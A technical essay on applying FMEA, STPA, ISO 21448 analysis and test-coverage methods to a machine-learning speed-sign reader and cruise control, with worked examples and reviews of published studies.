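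Covering all the seasons takes a year, and by then the first images are a year old. Torc lists incomplete data and outdated data as separate failures but does not discuss how fixing one can worsen the other. The Berlin team can capture low sun without waiting for winter by driving at dawn and dusk in July, but this does not work for snow.

### Where the process FMEA meets the product FMEA

The summer images belong in the pipeline's FMEA and the speeding car belongs in the cruise control's, with one entry appearing in both.

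| | Product FMEA | Process FMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Car speeds up in a 30 zone | Network misreads backlit signs |
| Failure mode | 30 read as 80 | Training images include no low sun |
| Cause | Network misreads backlit signs | Request omits season and time of day |

The effect in the process FMEA is the cause in the product FMEA, so a single failure chain runs from the data request to the vehicle. Suppliers and carmakers already link their analyses this way. SAE International's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026) covers design, software and process FMEA in one standard.

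Schmitt explains that severity ratings pass from the system's FMEA down to the pipeline's, and occurrence ratings pass back up. People who manage data requests would have little reason to give a season missing from the data a severity of 10 unless the product team told them that it can end with a car doing 80 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. They can tell the product team how likely such a gap is.

The pipeline team also needs to know how good the network has to be. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) presents a fault tree for a proximity alert that depends on recognising a sign. The tree lists insufficient model performance as a basic event, separate from random hardware failures, with its own probability budget. The process FMEA cannot produce such a budget. Bodo Seifert of TÜV Rheinland says the required rigour has to come from the system level.

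The process FMEA helps robustness tests mainly by listing known data gaps. The operating conditions include winter driving but the data request does not, so the team can identify low sun as a gap by comparing the two. The eight function failure types do not reveal it. The team can then enter low sun as a noise factor in the P-diagram and plan a test around it. It might film 30 signs with the sun behind them at 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 degrees and count how often the network reports a higher limit at each height. The comparison works only if somebody has included winter in the operating conditions.

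If the network fails when the sun is below 15 degrees and there is no time to retrain it, the team can add a rule outside the model. The car can calculate the sun's position from the date, time, location and heading, and rely on its map when the sun is low ahead. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study, describes engineers who patch known failure modes with such rules and add failures found in use to the examples they test the next model on.

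A failed vehicle test can also be traced back to the pipeline. Torc's Krzysztof Pennar warns that analysts who find a triggering condition tend to recommend better training data, when the fault may be a series of annotation errors. If the Berlin team had plenty of images of backlit 30 signs but its labellers had marked many of them as 80, adding more images labelled by the same people would reinforce the error.

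### A hazard analysis, a labelling step and new ratings

The 2025 version had two gaps. First, it began with a data request, although a team cannot know which data matters for safety until it knows the hazards. One of the method's developers, speaking as a safety assessor at the June event, said he would not be happy with a process FMEA done without a hazard and risk analysis. The second gap was labelling, which Torc's paper mentions only in a medical example under preprocessing. An earlier nine-stage pipeline by Amershi and colleagues, summarised in *An Empirical Study of Library Usage and Dependency in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2022), has a separate labelling stage.

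*The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) adds two stages. "Step Zero" defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system, and a new Step 5 constructs the ground truth or the reward signals. Ground truth means the answers that developers treat as correct, such as the label "30" on an image. A reward signal is a score that a system learns to maximise by trial and error. Reward signals can also be wrong. For example, a robot rewarded only for moving boxes quickly may learn to throw them. The paper illustrates both stages with applications to autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots.

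They also introduce severity, occurrence and detection criteria specific to machine learning, because the traditional ones had proved ambiguous. Occurrence, for instance, could be ambiguous when a data request leaves out winter. A press that makes one bad brush card in 10,000 puts a bad card in one motor in 10,000, but the data request puts the same flawed network in every car. "Occurrence" could then mean how often teams write such requests or how often the finished network misreads a sign, so two teams that agree on the facts could rate the same row 2 and 8.

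The 2026 paper also matches the method's documents to the requirements of ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 21448, ISO/TS 5083, ISO/IEC TR 5469 and UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products. A manufacturer could use this mapping to show an assessor which worksheet addresses which requirement.

The evidence that the method prevents failures is much weaker. In 2025, Torc said future work would have to provide a proof of concept, and Schmitt mentioned the company had spent several months trying the method on one of its models. The abstract of the 2026 paper calls the result a "proven, practice-driven methodology", but it reports no reduction in failures and no comparison with a team that worked without the method. Schmitt and Pennar helped develop the method they are reporting on, and no independent group appears to have published a trial of it.

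The nearest independent work is *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022), which adds a machine-learning system to the process FMEA of a simplified clinical workflow and finds that it fits smoothly. The paper is mainly about how a hospital uses a model, and its ratings are only illustrative. A more direct trial would take models that had failed in the field and give their development records to engineers who had not heard of the failures. Half the engineers would use the template, and the researchers would count how many of the failures each group predicted.

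### Good processes and bad models

Schmitt's comparison with a factory is weakest at the training step. The same press and the same material produce nearly identical brush cards, so engineers who control the process and measure a sample know a good deal about the rest. Training is much less repeatable. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes it as highly non-deterministic, and adds that a trained model's guarantees are only probabilistic and tied to its training data. Two training runs on the Berlin team's images could have identical process FMEAs and produce networks with the same test score that still differ on backlit signs.

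Torc accepts that the method is insufficient alone. Seifert and his colleagues say that it does not solve every problem, including that of hazards nobody has thought of. Pennar divides the evidence for a safe model into two parts, the process that produced it and the results of testing in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads. A completed template belongs to the first part and can show that the team considered labelling errors, but someone still has to test the car by driving it towards the sign in December.

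Some failures don't originate in the pipeline. A well-made network can interact with another feature in a way that neither team expected. In a summary of research on such behaviour, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute says that handling it requires detection and recovery while the system is running, along with safeguards in the system's architecture.

The method also assumes that the team can see how the model was made. Many developers adapt a network that another company has trained, using their own images. They can complete the rows for their own data, but for the original training they depend on what the supplier discloses. If the supplier discloses nothing, the rows for the first six steps stay partly empty, and the team has to test the network to look for weaknesses introduced in those steps.

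## The case that hazards arise without any component failing

A motorway exit has a 40 km/h sign beside its slip road. The camera in a passing car captures a sharp image, the network reads the sign correctly and in time, and the cruise control slows the car to 40, as its specification requires. But the car is staying on the motorway, and the lorry behind it is travelling at 80. An engineer who checked every component and every step of the training pipeline against its requirements would find no fault, because nobody had required the system to work out which lane a sign applies to.

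Two features that are safe on their own can also create a hazard together. Suppose a driver sets the cruise control to 100, and the sign reader lowers it to 60 at roadworks. The driver brakes for a queue and then presses "resume". The car accelerates to 100, the last speed the driver stored. Both the button and the sign reader work as designed.

A component can make an error and still meet its specification. A network required to read 99.9 percent of signs correctly may misread one in 1,000, and that sign may be one outside a school.

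Critics of FMEA argue that a team going through failures one at a time will miss hazards that arise without any component failing. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015), Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared FMEA and fault trees with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of MIT has developed since 2004. They note that FMEA and fault trees both treat an accident as a chain of events, and consider them less effective for software flaws, external noise and interactions between components.

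### STPA applied to the cruise control

STPA treats safety as a control problem. On this view, an accident happens when the people and machines controlling a process don't keep it within safe limits, whether or not anything has broken.

The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent. For the cruise control, the loss is death or injury in a collision. The car could cause a collision by driving too fast for the road or braking too hard for the traffic behind.

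They then draw the control structure, a diagram showing which people and components give commands and what information they get back. The driver sets a speed and can override the cruise control. The cruise control commands the engine and brakes, and receives information from the sign reader and the speed sensor. Each controller has a process model, which is its representation of what it controls. The cruise control's process model includes the current speed limit, and the driver's includes a belief about whether the car will slow down by itself.

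Next, the analysts look for ways each command could be unsafe. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) lists four, and the table applies them to the command to slow down for a new limit.

| Unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Controller does not give the command | Car stays at 80 after a 30 sign |
| Controller gives an unsafe command | Car brakes on the motorway for a slip-road sign |
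| Command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Car starts braking 60 metres before a 50 sign |
| Command stops too soon or lasts too long | Car stops braking at 60 because the sign has left the camera's view |

The rows resemble the function failure types in FMEA, but the analysts judge each command by the danger it creates in the circumstances, so they don't need a specification that the command violates.

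Finally, they write causal scenarios that explain how each unsafe command could arise. In the slip-road case, the sign reader may have sent a limit and a distance but no lane. In the 30 sign case, a driver used to the car slowing down by itself may react too late when it doesn't. Each scenario can lead to a new requirement, such as a rule that the cruise control may brake only for limits that apply to its own lane. The team could test that rule by driving past a series of exits on the main carriageway.

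### STPA and FMEA on the same system

Sulaman and colleagues applied STPA and FMEA to a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision and brakes if they do not react. STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA 21, for a total of 30 different hazards. They counted 13 hazards as shared, but in their table 11 STPA hazards correspond to 13 FMEA hazards, because two of the STPA entries were broader. By that table, 11 hazards came only from STPA and eight only from FMEA.

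They conclude that STPA and FMEA deliver similar results. Interactions between components, supposedly STPA's strength, accounted for only two of the 11 hazards that STPA alone found and none of the eight that FMEA alone found. Neither analysis found a hazard from human error. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for delayed or lost messages. The hazards that only FMEA found included an attacker posing as a sensor.

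Three of the hazards found only by STPA involved the car braking unnecessarily, the same failure that drivers of sign-reading cars complained about. FMEA can express this failure. Sulaman and colleagues use false brake activation as an example in explaining the method, but the analyst left it out of the table. A checklist with "unintended function" on it would probably have helped. Since one researcher carried out the FMEA and another the STPA, the study can't separate the effect of the method from that of the person using it.

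The experiment by Abdulkhaleq and Wagner is better controlled in this respect. They randomly divided 21 students into three groups of seven and had them analyse the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. STPA yielded significantly more software safety requirements than FMEA or fault trees, but took these largely inexperienced analysts longer. The students found all three about equally easy to use. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted the number of different requirements, so a trivial requirement had the same weight as one that prevents a crash.

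Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also summarise a comparison by Leveson and colleagues on an aircraft's wheel brakes. STPA found hazards that the aviation industry's standard process, which includes FMEA, had missed, particularly hazards involving software, human factors and operations. Leveson invented STPA, so this result needs independent confirmation. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* also favours STPA, but over functional hazard analysis rather than FMEA.

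*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) introduces DeepSTPA, which extends STPA with control actions from the development process and from inside the machine-learning functions. DeepSTPA found hazards that ordinary STPA missed, but it was more complex and took longer. This result supports looking inside the learned component, as the machine-learning failure lists do, but it does not show how FMEA would have performed on the same system.

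### From an insufficiency to a hazardous behaviour

ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, starts from what it calls functional insufficiencies. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) explain the two kinds in *STEAM & MoSAFE*. With an insufficiency of specification, the engineers asked for the wrong thing, such as a camera whose range is too short for the roads where it will be used. With a performance insufficiency, the component isn't good enough at what they asked for, such as a network that misses too many backlit signs.

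An insufficiency can stay hidden until a triggering condition activates it:

insufficiency + triggering condition → wrong output → hazardous behaviour

For the backlit sign, the triggering condition is low sun, the wrong output is "80" and the hazardous behaviour is speeding up in a 30 zone. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on further conditions, such as a pedestrian in the road, and on whether the driver reacts.

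Czarnecki and Kuwajima sort these conditions by what they affect. An obstacle's colour may affect whether a camera detects it but not how bad a collision would be. An icy road makes a collision more likely but does not change the obstacle's image. The obstacle's presence affects both detection and the danger of a collision. Engineers can therefore ignore colour when they calculate how dangerous late braking is, and ignore ice when they test the detector.

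Triggering conditions are hard to identify because they occur together. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example of a camera that misses fewer objects in bright light. The weather affects both the light and the camera's performance, and brightness by itself makes detection worse. An engineer who relied on the correlation and brightened every image would raise the share of missed objects from 5.5 to 5.66 percent, while shifting the images towards medium brightness would lower it to 5.39 percent.

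Czarnecki and Kuwajima doubt that engineers can always find the triggering condition. A network may miss an object because of its surroundings or some quality of the image that nobody can describe, and engineers may be unable to make a second image that differs only in that respect. They propose grouping operating conditions by road, weather and type of object, and measuring the error rate in each group. A team could then show that errors are rare enough without knowing what caused them, as long as the groups include the conditions in which the network performs badly.

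### Hands-off driving without a safety rating

Engineers may never start this search if they believe a component doesn't affect safety. ISO 26262 rates a malfunction by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it. Malfunctions with a low combined rating are labeled QM, for quality management, instead of getting a safety integrity level. Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm argue that developers often wrongly exempt QM-rated perception parts from further analysis.

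In their hands-off driving case, a car is on a road that resembles a motorway and runs close to a real one. The perception software places the car on the motorway and offers to take over the steering. The driver accepts, the software calculates a wrong path, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle or an object. The team rated severity and controllability at 2 out of 3 each. A severity of 2 means severe injuries that people would probably survive. The situation is uncommon, which helps keep the feature in the QM class, but ISO 21448 requires an assessment of the remaining risk whenever severity and controllability are both above zero, even if the situation is rare.

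Abbaspour and colleagues also question the assumption that the driver will step in. Drivers may not know which roads the feature can handle, so they may trust the offer even when it is wrong.

The researchers assume, without measuring it, that the remaining risk is too high, and they derive requirements that would reduce it. One is that the software may misjudge the type of road at most once in ten hours, which at 100 km/h is once every 1,000 kilometres. Their example target is one undesired event per million kilometres, so at most one misjudgement in 1,000 could be allowed to end in such an event. They suggest tightening the requirements until tests meet the target, but give no results. The case is a good argument for analysing QM-rated parts, but it does not show how dangerous hands-off driving is.

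### How many missed frames lead to a crash

A single missed detection rarely matters, because the car can brake slightly harder a moment later. Czarnecki and Kuwajima account for this in STEAM, an extension of the ISO 21448 chain that replaces the single wrong output with a sequence of errors over time. Their accompanying method, MoSAFE, works backwards from the vehicle's behaviour to identify which sequences are dangerous.

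In their main example, a car doing 15 m/s approaches a stationary vehicle 117.5 metres ahead. It brakes gently at 1 m/s² and would stop after

15² / (2 × 1) = 112.5 metres,

leaving a gap of five metres. If the perception system loses the vehicle, the car treats the road as clear and accelerates at 1 m/s². Once the vehicle reappears, the car can brake at up to 8 m/s².

The most dangerous moment to lose it turns out to be near the end, when the car has slowed to 2.5 m/s and is 8.2 metres away. After 1.97 seconds of acceleration, the car is doing 4.5 m/s and has only 1.3 metres left. It needs

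4.5² / (2 × 8) ≈ 1.3 metres

to stop, so it just touches the other vehicle. Longer interruptions can lead to worse collisions.

| Total time without braking | Highest possible impact speed | Injuries at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.97 s | No collision | None |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 5.3 m/s | None |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 7.8 m/s | Light to moderate |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 10.3 m/s | Severe, survival probable |
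| Over 3.57 s | 15 m/s | Life-threatening |

According to Czarnecki and Kuwajima, several short interruptions are never worse than a single one of the same total length at the worst moment. At ten frames a second, the approach takes 150 frames, and the car can't hit the vehicle if the detector misses it in fewer than 19 of them, no matter which.

MoSAFE then continues backwards through the software. A tracker between the detector and the brakes keeps track of an object for several frames after its last detection. The analysts calculate which patterns of missed detections would interrupt the braking despite the tracker. The calculation stops at the neural network because nobody can list the images that would make it produce such a pattern. Instead, the analysts set a limit on how often the pattern may occur and test the network against it.

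To check the method, Czarnecki and Kuwajima made a working self-driving program miss a stationary vehicle in a detailed simulator. Their model, adjusted to this program, predicted that up to 16 missed frames in a row would be safe, including nine that the tracker would bridge. They then simulated each run length from 23 to 27 missed frames 100 times. The car never crashed with 23 missed frames, crashed in 17 percent of runs with 24, and crashed in every run with 27.

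The model was cautious mainly because it assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as it could during the gap. Czarnecki and Kuwajima use the less cautious figure for their requirement, limiting the probability of 24 or more misses within the 56 frames that the car needs to stop. Even with zero crashes in 100 runs, the true crash rate could be as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence, so a team might prefer a limit closer to 16 misses.

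The researchers applied the method only to braking, accelerating and giving way, not to steering, and the model in their main example assumes perfect measurements of speed and distance. The method also depends on signals between components that people can interpret, such as the distance to an object. A system made up mainly of neural networks may have no such signals, in which case analysts cannot write the intermediate requirements.

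### Five frames and one patch of glare

How often a dangerous run occurs depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose the sign reader misreads 5 percent of frames and decides by majority vote over five. The vote fails if at least three frames are wrong. With independent errors, the probability is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%.

If all five frames are always right or wrong together, the vote fails 5 percent of the time, the same rate as a single frame and about 43 times the rate in the first calculation.

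Real errors will usually fall between these extremes. Suppose glare causes the system to misread all five frames at one sign in 100, and the remaining errors are independent and bring the overall misread rate to 5 percent. The vote then fails about 1.06 percent of the time. Glare causes only a fifth of the misread frames, but the vote fails about nine times as often as it would if all errors were independent.

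Fault tree calculations also assume that the basic causes are independent, an assumption that Gansch and colleagues criticise. Engineers can avoid this assumption for the vote by counting its failures in recorded approaches to a sign, instead of calculating them from the error rate for single frames.

### What a function-based FMEA leaves out

Supporters of function-based FMEA can answer much of this. They count any departure from the specified function as a failure, so their analysis covers the misread backlit sign even if the network's code and hardware are flawless. FMEA can also record bad specifications as causes. In the collision-avoidance study, one row lists an erroneous specification as a possible reason for miscalculating an object's speed.

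The reply works even for the slip-road sign if the team has defined the overall function well. If the function is "keep to the limit that applies to the car", braking for another lane's limit is an unintended function, caused by a missing requirement at a lower level of the specification. If the function is only "keep to the limit on the last sign", the car has performed it correctly, and the FMEA will have no row for the hazard. The method can reveal gaps between levels of the specification, but it relies on the top level being correct.

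The "resume" button is a harder case because the danger comes from two correct functions used in sequence. If one team analyses the button and another the sign reader, neither will find a failure. They would need to write a joint function for the speed after an interruption, and nothing in the eight failure types prompts them to do so. An STPA team would be more likely to notice the danger, because both features command the same engine and the driver is part of the diagram. Such a team would also be more likely to notice that drivers may come to rely on a feature too much.

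Errors within a permitted rate are also easy to miss. If the specification allows the network to misread 5 percent of frames, the errors can be scattered or come in long runs, and only the runs will affect the car. The team can add a limit on run length, calculated from the braking distances. When slowing from 100 to 50 km/h, the car covers the 48 metres between the braking points for comfortable deceleration and for the European cap in 1.7 seconds, or 51 frames at 30 a second. A longer run of misread frames, starting where the car should begin to brake, would then count as a failure and get its own row and test.

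STPA helps a team find missing requirements like these, but Sulaman and colleagues point out that it has no step for ranking hazards. A team with more scenarios than it can test would still need severity ratings, or something similar, to decide which to test first.

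## How much of the model's behaviour the planned tests reach

Campean and colleagues argue that robustness tests planned from an FMEA of the whole system also cover the behaviour of the learned component. "Cover" can mean at least three things. Failure-mode coverage means that every way the output can be wrong has a test. Cause coverage means that every known cause and noise factor has a test. Input coverage means that the tests adequately sample the scenes the car will encounter on the road.

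In one example, somebody has stuck a strip of black tape on a 30 speed-limit sign, closing the gap on the left of the 3. A driver can see that it is tape and still reads 30. The camera has no fault and delivers a sharp image on time, but the network classifies the sign as 80.

The plan already includes tests for this failure mode, because "30 read as 80" is a wrong value and has its own rows. The function-based analysis can guarantee this much coverage for any network, because its failure types include every way a single output can be wrong.

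Finding the cause is harder when the model misreads a sign because of tape on it. The analysis treats a wrong input as a failure of the preceding function, but here that function is the camera, which worked. The team could extend the chain to the road authority, though a sign that every driver can read has arguably not failed either. The team could still list tape as a noise factor, under the environment, which is one of the five usual sources of noise and also covers frost, heat and everything else outdoors. That category is too broad to prompt anyone to think of tape, so the plan will include a taped sign only if someone on the team has seen one or has read about attacks on sign recognition.

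Suppose the analysis lists tape on a sign as a possible cause of misreading, and the team tapes ten signs, all of which the network reads correctly. The planned tests now cover tape, but the network may still fail on a white sticker, or on the same tape at dusk.

Nobody can test every image. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) calculate in *CV-HAZOP* that a greyscale picture of only 640 by 480 pixels can take about 10^739,811 forms. Testers therefore sort inputs into classes and try a few members of each, which works if the members of a class behave alike. That is a fair assumption for a brush card, which will probably keep its shape at 30 degrees if it keeps it at −20 and at 80. The assumption may fail for a network, which may read a sign correctly with the sun 10 or 20 degrees above the horizon, yet misread it at 14, where the glare falls across the gap in the 3.

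*Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (2025), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, treats road traffic as an open context, one that nobody can specify in every detail. It concludes that nobody can specify complete training or test data for it either. The function-based argument therefore shows that the failure modes are covered, and their causes as far as the team knows them, but it does not show that the inputs are covered.

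### Ten noise factors at three levels

Even known noise factors are hard to cover, because they occur together. Suppose the team lists ten for the sign reader: sun height, weather, fading, stickers, dirt on the lens, camera tilt, viewing angle, speed, camera temperature and supply voltage. It tests each at three levels, such as dry, rain and snow for the weather. The number of combinations is

3¹⁰ = 59,049.

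At five minutes a run, a test track would need nearly seven months, day and night.

Engineers who follow Taguchi shorten such programmes with an orthogonal array, a selection of combinations in which each level of one factor is paired with each level of every other factor equally often. The standard array for up to 13 factors at three levels has 27 runs, which would take little more than two hours. Ten factors form 45 pairs with nine combinations of levels each, and each of these 405 combinations occurs in exactly three runs.

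The array does less well with triples. Ten factors form 120 groups of three, with 27 combinations each, or 3,240 in total. However the team assigns its factors to the columns of the standard array, at least 21 of the groups get only nine of their 27 combinations. The plan then leaves out at least

21 × (27 − 9) = 378

triples, about 12 percent. It can include at most a third of the combinations of four.

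For a window motor, this may not matter much. Frost, worn brushes and a weak battery each reduce the torque. If the losses roughly add up, the engineers can estimate each one from the 27 runs and predict the results for the combinations they skipped.

Engineers can't make such predictions for a network with strong interactions. It might read signs correctly in low sun, with fading or with a dirty lens, and under any two of these conditions, but misread nearly every sign when all three coincide. If that combination is among the 378 missing from the plan, the tests won't reveal the failure. Interactions can also lead the engineers to misinterpret the runs they did make. With ten columns in use, the joint effect of almost any two factors overlaps with the effect of a third, so the engineers might blame camera tilt for a problem that low sun and fading cause together.

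A combination that is in the plan may get only one sign. If the network misreads 5 percent of signs under those conditions, one sign will reveal nothing 95 percent of the time. The team would need 59 independent signs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one misreading:

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95.

Component tests are much faster than track tests. At 30 images a second, a computer gets through 59,049 images in 33 minutes, so a team with a good image generator has little reason to limit component tests to the array's 27 combinations and can keep the array for the track. However, faster computing will not show whether simulated mud looks like real mud, or identify an eleventh factor that nobody has thought of.

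### A catalogue of visual hazards

A team can supplement its own knowledge with a catalogue compiled by others. Zendel and colleagues made one for computer vision in general, using HAZOP, a guideword method from chemical engineering. They traced information from light sources, through the air and the objects in a scene, to the camera's optics and electronics, and then to the algorithm. This gave them 52 parameters across seven locations, and they combined the parameters with 17 guidewords.

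52 × 17 = 884

For each of the 884 combinations, they asked what it could mean and what harm it could do. The entries here simplify their examples.

| Location and parameter | Guideword | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Light source, intensity | More | Lit objects are overexposed |
| Object, texture | No | Algorithm finds nothing to match between two images |
| Several objects, reflectance | Close | Algorithm takes a mirrored scene for a real one |
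| Camera electronics, exposure | Less | Dark areas lose their detail |

Some combinations made no sense and others had several meanings. The work took nine experts a year, according to an ERCIM News article by Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, and the first catalogue had 947 entries.

The researchers then checked which hazards common test data left out. They chose stereo vision, which estimates distance by comparing the images from two cameras. Six experts found that 552 entries did not apply to it and that they could not judge another 106 from the images alone. They searched three public datasets for at least one example of each of the remaining 289 hazards.

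| Dataset | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI | 194 | 76 | 26% |

KITTI, recorded on real roads, has eight times as many image pairs as Middlebury 2014 but only a third more hazards, so collecting more images seems to be a slow way to find new kinds of hazard. The experts mostly found overexposure, underexposure, surfaces with little texture and objects that hid one another. Many effects of multiple light sources, the medium (such as fog) and the sensor were missing from all three datasets.

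To check that the hazards mattered, Zendel and colleagues outlined them in the images and ran six stereo algorithms. For every algorithm and dataset, the error rate inside the outlines was 1.05 to 2.23 times the rate in the images as a whole. Randomly placed boxes of the same size gave about the same error rate as the whole images, so the size of the areas did not explain the difference.

The KITTI results were erratic because the true distances came from a laser scanner, which reflections and very dark materials also disturb. True values existed for 46 percent of all pixels but for only 37 percent of those inside the outlines, where the algorithms had the most trouble.

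This is good evidence that experts can identify difficult scenes in advance. It is weaker evidence about learned components, because all six algorithms used hand-designed matching methods. In *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, Zendel (2017) extended the comparison to five datasets and nine algorithms, and again found that images with hazards tended to be difficult. Zendel also listed test cases that were still missing. The catalogue has since grown to over 1,000 entries, according to *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*. A sign-recognition team would still have to select the entries that apply to its camera and roads.

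### High coverage without fog

In defect-based testing, a method from software engineering, testers begin with a known type of defect, such as division by zero, and look for inputs likely to expose it. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) adapts the method to sets of test images. The tester picks a measure of data quality, identifies the type of defect it addresses, and adds images if the existing ones fall short of the target for that measure. The tester then checks whether the component performs worse on the new images, which would mean they are harder, and repeats the procedure with another measure.

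One of their measures resembles the count of pairs in an orthogonal array. It gives the share of all possible pairs of labels, such as "rainy" and "tram track", that occur in at least one test image:

coverage = (pairs of labels found / pairs of labels possible) × 100%.

Sahu and Carlan applied it to a network that marks railway tracks in pictures. The test images contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs, a coverage of 99.7 percent. But the weather labels were only sunny, rainy and cloudy. When the researchers added artificial fog to the images, the network's score fell from 57.7 to 43.9 percent. (The score measures how far the areas that the network marks overlap with the true ones.)

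The same thing could happen to the cruise-control team. Its 27 runs cover all 405 pairs as long as the weather can only be dry, rain or snow. If somebody adds fog as a fourth level, 27 new pairs appear, and coverage drops to

405 / 432 ≈ 94%,

although neither the tests nor the car has changed. A coverage score compares the tests with the team's list of conditions, so it can't reveal what is missing from the list.

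The second case study was a network that recognises stop signs in the German sign collection.

| Test images | Error counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | Missed stop signs | 3.3% |
| Pictures with artificial snow | Missed stop signs | 32.6% |
| Snowy pictures left after a monitor rejects unfamiliar ones | Missed stop signs | 7.9% |
| Pictures altered by an attack | False stop signs | 25.8% |
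| Pictures generated to trigger missing patterns of neuron activity | Missed stop signs | 98.3% |

The snow result is easy to use, because a team can enter snow as a noise factor and film snowy signs. The last row is much harder to interpret, because pictures generated to activate unusual combinations of neurons may resemble nothing on any road. Sahu and Carlan advise testers to check whether artificial cases can occur in the operating conditions. The check is very important for their method, which counts a test image as good if it makes the network fail, because a meaningless image can also make it fail.

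They also acknowledge that a single picture is enough to count a combination as covered, so complete coverage could mean just one foggy image for each pair. They lacked the resources to collect new pictures, so they altered existing ones. The case studies therefore show that the method finds weaknesses, but not that those weaknesses would cause the same error rates outdoors.

### What benchmarks and searches add to expert lists

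Corruption benchmarks apply standard alterations, such as blur, frost or noise, to existing pictures. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) matched two popular collections of alterations against the CV-HAZOP catalogue. Of the 50 different alterations, 45 could lead to a hazard, and 31 of those could also be varied continuously. These 31 corresponded to just eight catalogue entries. The version of the catalogue the researchers used had 1,470 entries, of which 954 were relevant to altered images.

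A network could therefore pass all 31 alterations and have been tested on less than 1 percent of the relevant hazards. The figure depends on how the researchers matched the two lists, since blur, for example, can have several causes. But a standard corruption changes the pixels of an existing picture, so it cannot easily reproduce some kinds of hazard in the catalogue, such as a second lamp behind a sign or the sign's reflection in a shop window.

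A catalogue, on the other hand, gives no amounts. "Frost on the lens" does not tell the team how much frost to test. Hu and colleagues set the amount by experiment. About 2,000 people tried to recognise cars in altered pictures, and the researchers calculated how strong each alteration could be before people did worse. They expressed the strength as a visual change Δ, which is 0 for a change that nobody notices or that improves the picture and approaches 1 as the picture loses its information. For frost, the resulting requirement is

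accuracy on frosted pictures with Δ ≤ 0.84 must be at least the accuracy on the originals.

A similar experiment with speed signs would give the team a defensible top level for each noise factor. It would also exclude the almost black pictures that made some camera-failure results hard to judge. Hu and colleagues applied their requirements to 13 image classifiers and found weaknesses that other methods had missed. Newer networks may well do better on the same pictures, but the requirements still apply because they describe human performance and do not depend on how the network works.

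Measuring how much a picture has changed is a poor substitute for measuring how much of the model's behaviour the tests reach. In a small trial reported in *A framework for the automation of testing computer vision systems*, Wotawa, Klampfl and Jahaj (2021) altered five pictures and calculated their similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical. Fog reduced the similarity to 0.41 but caused no errors. Changing some pixels reduced it only to 0.93, yet the network no longer recognised distant objects.

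Experts cannot list some of a model's weaknesses because they have no names for them. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, point out that people break a difficult scene down into lighting, weather and objects, while a network works with pixel values. They propose that engineers first list such conditions and check how often each occurs in the data. Engineers then use another network to compress the images into a simpler numerical form and look there for cases the list has missed.

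A search can also use the tested network's outputs. *Vision Checklist* (Du, Legastelois and colleagues, 2022) includes an algorithm that looks for a small change to a picture that alters the network's classification. In the paper's example, the classification changed from cougar to lion. No team would have entered that change in a P-diagram, because nobody could have described it beforehand. However, the search does not show whether the camera will ever capture such a picture, and it can only start from pictures the tester already has.

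These studies are evidence against relying on general headings such as "environment", and they support the case for prompts specific to machine learning. They do not show that such prompts are enough, because the railway labels came from specialists in testing learned components and still did not include fog. An analysis of the training pipeline would have caught the omission only if the stated operating conditions included fog. None of the studies started from an FMEA, so they do not show how many of the weaknesses a team would have found with one.

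### How the rest of the car can hide an error

Tests of the whole car include the real lens, the delays between components and the feedback from the car's own motion, which are missing from image datasets. They also show which errors matter for safety. In an example from Willers and colleagues, a network's failure to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away hardly affects safety when the car is travelling at 30 km/h.

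Downstream parts that make a fault harmless can also hide it from testers. ETSI bases its fault model on the usual software-testing distinction between an error (a person's mistake), a fault (the resulting flaw in the system) and a failure (the visible departure from what the system should do). It notes that a fault may never become visible if other functions shield or correct it. For machine learning, ETSI extends the idea of a fault to flaws in the data. The fault model consists of definitions and includes no measurements of how often faults are masked.

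In the cruise-control example, a network that reads the same worn 30 sign as 80 could produce quite different test results.

| Situation | What the car does | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Map contains the 30 limit and overrides the camera | Stays at 30 | Pass |
| Map has no entry, but a lorry ahead is doing 30 | Stays behind the lorry | Pass |
| Temporary sign at roadworks, road ahead clear | Speeds up | Fail |

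Suppose the network misreads 2 percent of all signs, and the map corrects the error at 95 percent of the signs on the test route. The testers will see the wrong speed at one sign in 1,000. In roadworks where the map has no entries, the same network will give the wrong speed at one sign in 50.

Two errors can also cancel out. At 100 km/h, a delay of one second makes the car brake 28 metres too late. If the sign reader also underestimates the distance by 28 metres, the car brakes in the right place. A later update that removes the delay will make it brake too early, and the engineers may suspect the update.

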